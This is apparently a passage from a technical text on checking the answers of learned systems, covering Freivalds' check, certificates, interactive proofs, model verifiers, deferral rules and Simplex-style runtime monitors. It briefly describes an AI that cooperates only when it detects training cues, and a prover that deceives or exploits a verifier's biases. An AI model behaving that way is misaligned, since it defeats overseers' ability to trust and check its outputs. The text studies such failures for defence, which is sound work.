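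### Faults that nobody planted

The proofs about the game don't directly apply to ordinary failures. They require a trigger chosen at random after the original function is fixed, whereas an ordinary fault comes from the training data and the design of the network. There may also never have been a clean version of the network to compare with.

This undermines the voting detector in particular, because newly trained models may have the same fault. Other forecasters trained on the same mild winters as the one in section 3 would probably make the same mistake, so their vote would confirm it. Christiano and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. Their main concern is a system that learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest it is in training and to stop cooperating when those cues are missing, which would be a malign failure in the sense of section 5.

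Detectors that examine the network's mechanism seem more promising, since the part that recognises training might behave differently when the cues of training are missing. The impossibility result for circuits may also matter less, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce the special circuits used in its proof, and a developer can study the whole training process. Trained networks are still hard to interpret, though, and nobody has proved that a mechanistic detector works for them.

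Many ordinary failures involve no abnormal mechanism. A classifier that mistakes a blurry fox for a dog may be using the same features it uses for dogs, and its loss on the fox image would then rise and fall with its losses on trusted photographs of dogs. A network may also solve a new kind of problem correctly with a mechanism it never used on the trusted data, and the detector would then raise a false alarm. The detector would treat a fault that also affects the trusted data as normal, and a bias present throughout the training data could affect far more than 5% of the trusted examples.

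Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested their method on an unaltered image classifier, where nobody had planted a weakness. The version that compares all test images at once detected images that an attacker had subtly changed to cause errors, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.98 depending on the attack. On a standard benchmark of unusual images, the version that gives immediate results did not beat the best simpler detectors.

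The results on removing faults apply whether an attacker or the training process caused them. They require a model that is accurate on average, which a developer can test. But the developer must also know that the true answers follow a simple pattern, such as a nearly linear one, and nobody knows of such a pattern for recognising photographs or for advising the charity in section 2.

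## Checking each answer instead of the procedure that produced it

The knapsack program at the end of section 2 checks that the language model's packing fits into the bag. This catches every packing that is too heavy, however the model produced it, so nobody needs to know which inputs lead to that mistake.

A check is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer, or does so only with a small, known probability. Checking one answer for one input is often much easier than proving something about a whole network (section 4), which means covering every input in a region. It can also take far less computation than computing the answer again.

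### Freivalds' check

Multiplying two matrices, which are square tables of n × n numbers, takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. Suppose a fast procedure that nobody trusts receives matrices A and B and returns C as their product. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test whether C is right:

1. Toss a fair coin n times to get a list r of zeros and ones.
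2. Multiply B by r, which gives a new list of n numbers, and multiply A by that list.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two resulting lists differ.

If C = AB, the lists always agree. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The lists differ in position i by d × rⱼ plus a sum that does not depend on rⱼ. At most one of the two possible values of rⱼ makes this total zero. So whatever the other coin tosses were, the test catches the error with probability at least 1/2.

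For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the procedure returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), the lists are (41, 93) and (41, 94), so the test rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both lists are (19, 43), so the test accepts C. The test catches this error exactly when the second toss gives a 1.

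The probability that twenty independent tests all miss a wrong matrix product is at most 1/2²⁰, just under one in a million. Each test takes about 3n² multiplications for n × n matrices. For n = 10,000, twenty tests take about 6 billion multiplications, while recomputing the product takes a trillion. Below n = 60, recomputing takes fewer multiplications than twenty tests.

The one-in-a-million probability is over the coin tosses, which the user makes after receiving C. It does not depend on how common the input is, so the bound holds for every A, B and C, including those an attacker has chosen. Suppose the procedure fails only when the first entry of A is 7,391,246. Tests on random matrices would almost certainly miss this failure, and a shift in the inputs could make it common. Freivalds' check would almost certainly catch the error the first time it occurred.

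The procedure must not have access to the tosses in advance. If it had access to the second toss in the example, which is 0, it could put anything in the second column and still pass the check. The arithmetic also has to be exact, because a check that tolerates rounding errors will let other errors of that size through.

A system that asks for a new answer after each rejection gives wrong answers more chances to pass. After 1,000 wrong answers, the probability that at least one has passed all twenty of its tests can be as high as 0.1%. Forty tests per answer would reduce that maximum to about one in a billion.

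### Program checkers and certificates

*Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) builds on Freivalds' method and on the *program checkers* of Blum and Kannan. A program checker tests a program's answer to one input, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. The method in section 9 for adding numbers with a faulty program is similar, but it also corrects the errors.

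A *certifying algorithm* makes checking easier by returning a certificate along with its answer. Suppose a procedure reports that the largest whole number dividing both 1,071 and 462 is 21. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides both, but not that it is the largest. If the procedure also returns −3 and 7 as its certificate, the user can verify that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 21, so it cannot be larger than 21.

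*Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* compares certificates to tax returns. Finding the best way to file may involve searching much of the tax code, but an auditor needs to look only at the rules the return uses. The essay also contrasts certifying compilers, which justify each translation of a program, with certified compilers, which have been proved in advance to translate every program correctly. The advance proof is harder to produce but rules out later failures.

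A learned procedure can sometimes prove that a program it writes is correct. In the talk *Lean*, De Moura (2026), chief architect of the programming language Lean, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib and proved the new code correct for every possible input. The proof concerns only the program, so users don't have to understand the AI that wrote it.

### Interactive proofs

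Some claims have no known short certificate but can still be checked through a series of questions. For example, someone might claim that no renaming of the towns on one road map would turn it into another. Large maps have too many renamings to check one by one, so the checker secretly picks one of the two maps by tossing a coin, renames its towns at random, and asks the claimant which map it came from. If the claim is true, a claimant with enough computing power can always tell. If it is false, the renamed map could equally well have come from either, so any answer is a guess, and the chance of twenty right answers in a row is less than one in a million.

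In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier, which does not need to trust it. Such proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if answering it would take impractically long.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to act as the prover for its own answers. The verifier is an ordinary program that people have written and analysed. The resulting guarantees have different scopes:

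| Property | Belongs to | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness: a wrong answer passes with probability at most s | Verifier | Every input, answer and prover |
| Completeness: an ideal prover can always get the right answer through | Verifier | Every input |
| Success: the model's own answer passes with probability β | Model | Average over a distribution of inputs |

Soundness holds even for a prover with unlimited computing power and a description of how the verifier works. The success rate is only an average over inputs, because training cannot ensure that the model finds a proof the verifier accepts for every input. If the inputs change, the model may fail to prove many more of its answers, but each wrong answer still passes with probability at most s.

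A user may also want to know what share of the accepted answers is wrong. This share is at most s/β, because wrong answers pass on at most a share s of all inputs, while a share β of all answers pass. With s = one in a million and β = 60%, fewer than 2 in a million accepted answers are wrong. But if the model can prove only one answer in a million, the bound is too weak to be useful, and the verifier needs a smaller s.

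Amit and colleagues train such a model either by having it imitate records of successful proofs or by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepts. They test both methods on a simple arithmetic task and note that a modified form of the second has since become widely used to train large language models.

### When the computation depends on human judgement

Standard interactive proofs require a precise description of the computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies computations that also consult something outside the program, such as a human expert or a large database. It uses a single prover, whereas earlier proposals had two AI models argue against each other, which assumes that the models are equally capable and that one is truthful.

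No such method can work for every computation, because if the result depends on all of the expert's answers, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require the result to stay the same when any small fraction ε of the answers changes. Suppose a program asks an expert 100,000 questions and ε is 1%. To pass off a false result, a prover has to falsify more than 1,000 answers. If the prover must commit to all the answers first, the verifier can ask the expert 1,000 of the questions, chosen at random, and the chance of missing every false answer is about 1 in 23,000. The number of questions the verifier needs to ask grows in proportion to 1/ε. The rest of the protocol proves that the program handled the answers correctly. The most efficient versions are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

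The condition is restrictive for one of Chen and colleagues' motivating examples, a long legal contract in which every passage must be right. If the contract has 1,000 passages, changing one answer can change the verdict. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But with five people per passage, three false answers out of 5,000 can still change the verdict, so ε has to be below 0.06%. The verifier would then need about 1,700 judgements, more than the 1,000 needed for one person to check every passage. The method suits results that depend on many judgements together, such as an average rating.

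People also make mistakes when checking. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that each further check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose someone runs Freivalds' tests by hand, gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake leads them to reject the product. A correct product then has a 95% chance of passing five tests but an 82% chance of passing twenty.

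### Language models as provers

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can convince sound verifiers. Its benchmark has 100 tasks. Some require a single certificate, some require several rounds of questions, as with the road maps, and others use existing tools for checking mathematical proofs and programs. Every claim in the benchmark was true, and a false one would have passed with probability at most 1 in 8 million.

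Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 tasks on average and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. Some failures had little to do with finding a proof. Among the failed runs on the 40 multi-round tasks, 44% of Sol's and 58% of Terra's involved mistakes in following the protocol or using tools. An expert's hints for solving each of these 40 tasks raised Terra's score on them from 9 to 22. These failures left true claims unproved but didn't cause anyone to accept a false one.

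### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the work took about six weeks, and the mathematician Daniel Litt said no human understood the proof yet.

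The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. They didn't need to understand it or know how Claude had found it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms. A mistake by Claude could have caused the kernel to reject the file, but not to accept an invalid step.

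The kernel is also a program and could have a bug, which a long search for an acceptable proof might find by accident. The communities therefore ran several independent checkers. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. One checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds and another just under 28 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news report.

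These checks establish that the formal statement follows from Lean's three standard axioms. People still have to confirm that the statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. If the statement mistakenly imposed conditions that no number can meet, it would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

Here the statement was short, and other people had written it before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how it became part of Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. According to the Hong Kong news report *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026), two separate comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's definition exactly. A reader who trusts the checkers therefore has to examine only that definition and the ones it depends on, and can ignore almost all of the 17 million lines.

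In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, as a paper with accompanying Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen found that the code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does represent a solution, but Lean's check of the code does not verify the written argument.

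In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense, and described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. After the release of the Lean code, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official problem description does not accept without proof of further properties. A proof checker cannot resolve this objection, because the dispute is about which theorem the prize problem asks for.

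### Where no sound check is available

A sound check needs a standard that a program can apply, and the charity in section 2 has no such standard for good financial advice. A program could verify that the figures in a proposed budget add up, but that wouldn't show that the budget is a good plan.

Even with a clear standard, a certificate can be much harder to find than the answer. A timetable without clashes is its own certificate, since anyone can check it for clashes. If no such timetable exists, a proof of that may have to rule out an enormous number of possibilities, and nobody knows whether a short proof always exists. A network may also find the best knapsack packing immediately without producing a proof that nothing beats it. The bound F from section 2 might show that the packing is within 1% of the optimum, which is enough for many users. A verifier that required a proof of optimality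 would reject the packing even though it is optimal.

One way around these problems is to train a second model as the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, consider programming tasks whose requirements are partly in ordinary language and impractical to formalise. Their verifier learns from labelled examples. Their goal is to minimise its worst-case error over all inputs, but training can only reduce the average or largest error on those examples, so the verifier is another learned procedure whose failures nobody has described.

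Zhang and colleagues add that a prover could exploit the biases of a model used as a checker, such as a preference for long answers or for text the model wrote itself. They would accept a model as a checker only with a proven limit on how often it passes false claims, whatever the prover does.

### A model verifier on Humanity's Last Exam

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested verifiers without such a limit. One language model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second model, the verifier, can accept the argument, reject it or challenge one of the claims, for up to 12 turns. The system treats an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the first model has not changed it.

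On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this worked fairly well. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 84% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 52% of the others. The results were different on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many academic fields:

| Prover / verifier | Share accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
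|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59% | 31% |

For the first pair, an accepted answer was less likely to be right than one the system had set aside. For the second, accepted answers were about as likely to be right as the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate. The strongest pair still separated right answers from wrong ones, but 41% of the answers it accepted were wrong. On its 25 engineering questions, 5 of the 16 accepted answers and 5 of the other 9 were right, though this sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

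The gap is a difference between two accuracies, so nobody can compute it without the right answers, although Sedoc and colleagues describe its disappearance as a warning sign that doesn't require them. A user with new questions would see only the verdicts, and the first pair accepted nearly a third of its answers.

A model verifier's verdict is therefore best treated as a confidence score, which a developer has to test on labelled questions, as in section 7. Sedoc and colleagues also assume that the prover is defending the answer it believes is best. Measurements made under that assumption would not cover a prover that tries to deceive the verifier.

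### After a rejection

Even a sound check cannot supply the right answer. When Freivalds' check rejects C, the user knows that C is wrong but still doesn't know the product. The user can run the fast procedure again, but on a hard enough input it might never produce an answer that passes. For a matrix product, the user can always fall back on the slow method. *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* gives the example of an aircraft in difficult weather, which constantly needs good decisions. If it has neither time for another attempt nor a safe default, rejecting an answer can be as dangerous as acting on a wrong one.

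## Handing the decision to a slower or safer procedure

When a decision procedure abstains, raises an alarm or has its answer rejected, a backup has to make the decision. The backup might be a larger model, a person, an exact algorithm or an automatic braking system. Using a backup takes time or money, so a designer needs a rule for when to use one.

### When deferring is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that the fast procedure fails on a given input, q the probability that the backup fails on it, L the loss from a failure, and c the cost of running the backup. Deferring is worthwhile when

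(p − q) × L > c.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states a general version of this rule and traces it to Chow, whose rule for declining to answer appeared in section 7. Chow's rule uses only p, but a decision to defer also depends on q. If a photograph is too blurry for anyone to identify, p and q are both high, and deferring wastes money.

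Suppose a company uses a fast model to file invoices. Correcting a misfiled invoice costs 50. A clerk can file an invoice at a cost of 2 and misfiles 1% of them. Deferring to the clerk saves money on average when p, the model's chance of misfiling the invoice, is above 5%, because at 5% the expected saving on corrections, (0.05 − 0.01) × 50, equals the clerk's cost of 2. Out of 1,000 invoices, 100 are handwritten, and the model misfiles 30% of those and 1% of the rest.

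| Invoices sent to the clerk | Clerk's cost | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,950 | 1,950 |
| All 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| The 100 handwritten ones | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| 100 printed ones | 200 | 1,950 | 2,150 |

A poor estimate of p can remove the whole saving. If the model is calibrated but reports the average risk, 3.9%, for every invoice, the company never defers, because 3.9% is below the threshold, and it pays 1,950. If the model reports a low risk for the handwritten invoices and a high risk for 100 unusual-looking printed ones, the company pays 2,150, more than it would pay with no clerk.

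Some systems have a chain of backups, each slower than the last. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) shows that the best rule for such a chain compares, at each stage, the expected cost of answering now with the expected cost of continuing optimally. Deferring more cases can lower accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested chains of three models that look for five types of false or unsupported statement, with each model passing the cases it was least confident about to the next. For one type, every amount of deferral tested at the first stage lowered accuracy.

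### Deferring in the game Doom

Bailo first measured how much deferral helps when the backup has all the time it needs, then tested it with less time than it needs. The study is small and has a single author, and its live part used only one map.

Doom is a shooting game in which the player fights through rooms to find an exit. Every half second of game time, a fast model receives a text description of the situation and picks a command, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item or opening a door. The test set had 900 questions from 42 games, 600 about commands and 300 about weapons. Hand-written rules supplied the right answers. The backup was Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters that reasons in writing before it answers. On its own, it got 69% of the command questions right.

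Each fast model then handed over the 30% of command questions on which it was least confident. AUROC, as in section 7, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Fast model | AUROC | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with 30% deferred | Gain over deferring a random 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.89 | 56% | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya, trained on the game | 0.87 | 59% | 72% | 11 points |
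| Laya, decision version | 0.77 | 59% | 67% | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 59% | 60% | −2 points |

The gain rose with AUROC and had little to do with the fast model's own accuracy. Across nine models not trained on the game, each tested with two orderings of the options, the rank correlation between AUROC and gain was 0.87. The base version of Laya came close to the 76% it would have reached by handing over only its mistakes.

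The model's confidence was only roughly informative. It was high in fights, where the model was right 98% of the time, and low when the player should have headed for the exit, which the model never chose. Within one kind of situation, its AUROC was 0.52, about the same as guessing, so it would be of little use for choosing which decisions of a single kind to hand over.

Bailo had picked the best model and the 30% rate using the same questions that measured the gain. Choosing them on half the games and measuring on the other half reduced the gain from 15 points to 13. With the options in random order, the gain was 8 points, and the combination scored about 5 points below Qwen3.6 alone, though that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore supports deferral as a way to call the slow model less often, but gives little evidence that the pair is more accurate than the slow model alone.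 Deferral can also lower accuracy when the fast model is the better one. doomGemma, a model trained on the game, scored 86% alone and 84% after handing 30% of its decisions to Qwen3.6.

In live play, a decision is due every half second, and Qwen3.6 wrote a median of 1,300 tokens (pieces of words) for each one. Bailo therefore called it only when the fast model had been unsure three times in a row or the player seemed to be stuck. The game continued while Qwen3.6 was reasoning. In most versions, its plan then guided play until the plan succeeded or failed, the player took heavy damage, or 45 seconds had passed.

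Bailo ran 33 three-minute games with 11 variants of the system, and no variant reached the exit. In the variants with lasting plans, the typical plan took effect 6 to 29 seconds after the picture it was based on. In the three main variants, all 25 failed plans ended at a closed door, and in 17 of those cases Qwen3.6 wrote that it needed a key. Bailo had told Qwen3.6 that some doors need keys, but the game's description didn't show which doors were locked.

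One control replaced the reasoning with a fixed command to explore. The player covered as much of the map as with the best reasoning variants and opened slightly more doors, but died about twice as often. With only three games per variant, the difference in deaths may be due to chance. Exploring was never the right answer under the rules used to label the 900 questions, so the offline test could not have measured how useful it was.

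In a setting like this, the cost c in the deferral rule has to include whatever goes wrong while the backup is still working.

### Replaying a recorded routine

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary software by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The first time the agent completes a task, such as adding a contact to a phone, a language model turns the steps into a small program. This program is the fast procedure. On later runs, the agent replays it without calling a language model at each step, which made web tasks 8.5 to 13 times faster.

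After each action, the program checks that the screen looks as expected, for example that the "First name" field is visible. If it doesn't, the replay stops and the full agent carries on from the current screen.

On a set of 15 phone tasks, this check raised the number completed by an average of 0.67 over three pairs of runs, which could be chance. Li attributes the small gain to the use of short test tasks, which rarely go off course and so seldom give the check anything to catch.

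The check also misses some failures, as some programs ran to the end and passed every screen check without completing the task. One filled in the contact form and pressed Save, but no contact appeared. PreAct therefore tests each new program before saving it. It resets the phone or computer, runs the program again and uses the benchmark's own evaluator to decide whether the task was completed. Without this test, the agent solved fewer tasks on its second attempt than on its first. Across three benchmarks of 6 to 15 tasks, the agent solved between 1.75 and 2.6 more tasks with the test than without it.

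On the web tasks, the test rejected about 83% of the programs. At first, PreAct had no backup when no program was left, and it solved an average of 2 out of 12 tasks on the second attempt. When Li had the full agent take over in those cases, the average rose to 6.25.

### The Simplex architecture

At 20 metres per second, a car travels 120 metres in six seconds, the shortest typical delay for lasting plans in the Doom games. A backup for a moving vehicle therefore has to be fast, and the usual choice is a simple procedure that engineers can analyse completely. The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It has three parts:

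- The **main controller** performs well, but nobody has verified it. It can be a neural network.
- The **backup controller** is simple enough to verify. It may do nothing more than brake.
- The **monitor** decides at short intervals which of them is in control.

The monitor relies on the *recoverable set*, which contains every state from which the backup can still keep the system safe. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state is its speed and its distance from the obstacle. A car at speed v with braking deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s and 5 m/s². If the monitor decides every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel another 2 metres before the brakes come on, so the monitor has to switch while the obstacle is at least 42 metres away.

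This assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula for trains that allows for the worst the main controller could do in that time. If the car could accelerate at 3 m/s², it would be moving at 20.3 m/s when the brakes came on, and the required distance would be about 43.2 metres.

The car never hits the obstacle if three conditions hold: the monitor is sound, the switch comes in time, and the physical model is right. The argument is short:

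1. The car starts in the recoverable set, with enough room to stop.
2. At each decision, the monitor works out where the main controller could take the car before the next decision. If every such state is in the recoverable set, the main controller stays in charge, and the car still has room to stop when the next decision comes.
3. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately. The car is still in the recoverable set, so the backup can stop it in time.

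This argument holds no matter how the main controller works. If the backup always stops at least a metre short of the obstacle from any recoverable state, the whole system does too. Like the skier's bound in section 3, this bound covers the whole system, but it concerns physical safety instead of cost.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the run-time layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. They argue that good test scores for one model don't show that the whole system will behave safely. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no new experiments.

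### Is the monitor sound?

A monitor can protect a car only from obstacles it detects. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a laser-based detector that involves no learning and has a proof of what it can detect. The detector is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Detection of small obstacles is therefore guaranteed only at short range, which limits how fast the car can travel and still be guaranteed to stop in time.

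In a simulator, Bansal and colleagues made a learned driving system miss a parked obstacle in its lane. The system crashed in all ten runs without a monitor. With the monitor it never crashed, but it also never finished the route because its backup could only stop.

False alarms were a bigger problem when the obstacle stood in the next lane. The original monitor had no information about lanes, so it often stopped the car unnecessarily, and only one run in ten reached the end. When Bansal and colleagues gave the monitor the learned system's estimate of where the lanes were, seven in ten finished, still without a crash.

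Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles survives when the monitor uses a learned lane estimate, provided that the estimate is correct and does not depend on the obstacle detector. They argue that a car with wrong lane estimates is dangerous anyway, because it may drift into oncoming traffic. But they calculate that if both the lane estimator and the obstacle detector fail, the risk is higher than with the original monitor. In their test system, both outputs come from the same network and sensors, so a single cause, such as glare, could plausibly affect both.

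A monitor can also send a plan back for revision before braking. In a second simulator, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position to the planning program, and 29 of 39 runs then reached the end of the route. The proof still holds because the monitor checks the revised plan as it did the original, and the backup takes over if the revised plan fails too.

### Does the switch come in time?

Neural networks usually run on hardware and software designed to be fast on average, and their delays vary widely. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, therefore divide one computer into two isolated parts. The network runs in one part under an ordinary operating system, and the monitor and backup run in the other under a system built to meet deadlines. The backup takes over if the network's answer is late or unsafe. The separation also stops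 an attacker who gains control of the network's part from reaching the brakes. Nesti and colleagues tested this design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

The monitor also takes time, and in the braking example each extra 0.1 seconds of delay requires another 2 metres of distance. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) computed the recoverable sets for a wheeled robot in advance, which took over an hour and a half for each setting of the backup. While the robot was driving, the monitor only had to look up whether a state was in the set. Over 81,749 decisions, the lookup took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, out of the 50 available. The maximum was measured rather than proved, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

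### Does the physical model hold?

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s² instead of 5. The car now needs 50 metres to stop, plus 2 for the delay. If the monitor still switches at 42 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the monitor's calculation was correct for the braking rate it assumed.

Jäger and colleagues measured how much such errors matter. Their robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path while they repeatedly made the main controller steer the wrong way. The monitor predicted the robot's position a fixed time ahead and switched to the backup if the predicted state was not recoverable. The table gives the largest distance from the path, in metres:

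| Prediction time | Simulation using the proof's equations | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 s | Not tested | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Predicting one step ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs simulated with the proof's own equations. With the same setting, the real robot strayed more than 11 metres from the path, and only the longest prediction time kept it within the limit in every test. That time was found by trial and error, so the real robot's safety rests on tests and not on the proof. Jäger and colleagues then used a prediction time of 0.6 seconds to protect a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. The robot stayed within about 0.4 metres of the path, but there were only three runs.

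A designer can instead assume the worst about the physics and relax the assumption as evidence comes in. Feng and colleagues do this with a *shield*, a monitor that overrides any action it can't show to be safe. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is an unknown linear function of the commanded acceleration. The shield starts with cautious limits on this function and tightens them using noisy measurements from the journey.

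If the engineers are sure only that the car's brakes achieve at least 3 m/s², the monitor must switch at 68.7 metres. If measurements later establish a minimum of 4.5 m/s², it can wait until 46.4 metres. Measurements can be misleading, so a guarantee based on them holds with a stated probability. It also assumes that the relation between command and acceleration stays the same, and a patch of ice would change it. Another of Feng and colleagues' shields allows for a track whose slope varies, but it needs a known limit on how quickly the slope can change.

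### Where there is no recoverable set

Stopping is a good backup only where standing still is safe. The proof by Bansal and colleagues assumes that obstacles don't move. It also covers vehicles driving away from the car, but not a lorry coming towards the car.

In software, a weaker arrangement is often good enough. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, propose monitors for learned components of an operating system, the software that shares out a computer's memory and processor time. A typical rule is that no task ready to run should wait more than 100 milliseconds. If a learned scheduler breaks the rule, the monitor can replace it with an older, hand-written one. This happens after the violation, so the monitor only limits how long the bad behaviour lasts, but a delayed task usually does no lasting harm.

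Until an assistant sends an email, doing nothing is usually a safe backup. Once it sends one to the wrong person, the harm may be lasting, with no action that can undo it. The monitor therefore can't wait for signs of trouble, as it can when a car is still 60 metres from an obstacle. It has to judge in advance whether this particular email is harmful, and section 10 found no sound check for questions like that. PreAct has a related problem because it tests new programs by performing the task a second time, which Li notes would send an email or submit a payment twice.

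Conversation is harder still, because the relevant state includes what the other person believes and intends to do. A monitor can't measure that, and nobody has equations for how the next reply will change it. Silence is also not always a safe backup, since someone halfway through instructions for dealing with a gas leak may be worse off if the assistant stops.

Designers can sometimes create a recoverable set where none existed. A mail program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and an agent can work on a copy of the files. Li suggests trial runs in an isolated environment and transactions that can be rolled back. Delaying a message gives a slow backup the time it lacked in Doom, but this helps only if the backup recognises that the message is bad.

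A hard limit requires no such judgement. Suppose the charity in section 2 lets a language model pay its bills, a simple program blocks any payment that would bring the day's total above 200, and the treasurer reviews the account every week. If the model has no other way to move money, the charity can lose at most 1,400 between reviews, whatever the model does. The limit would not stop the model from emailing the donor list to a stranger, and no backup could make the list private again.
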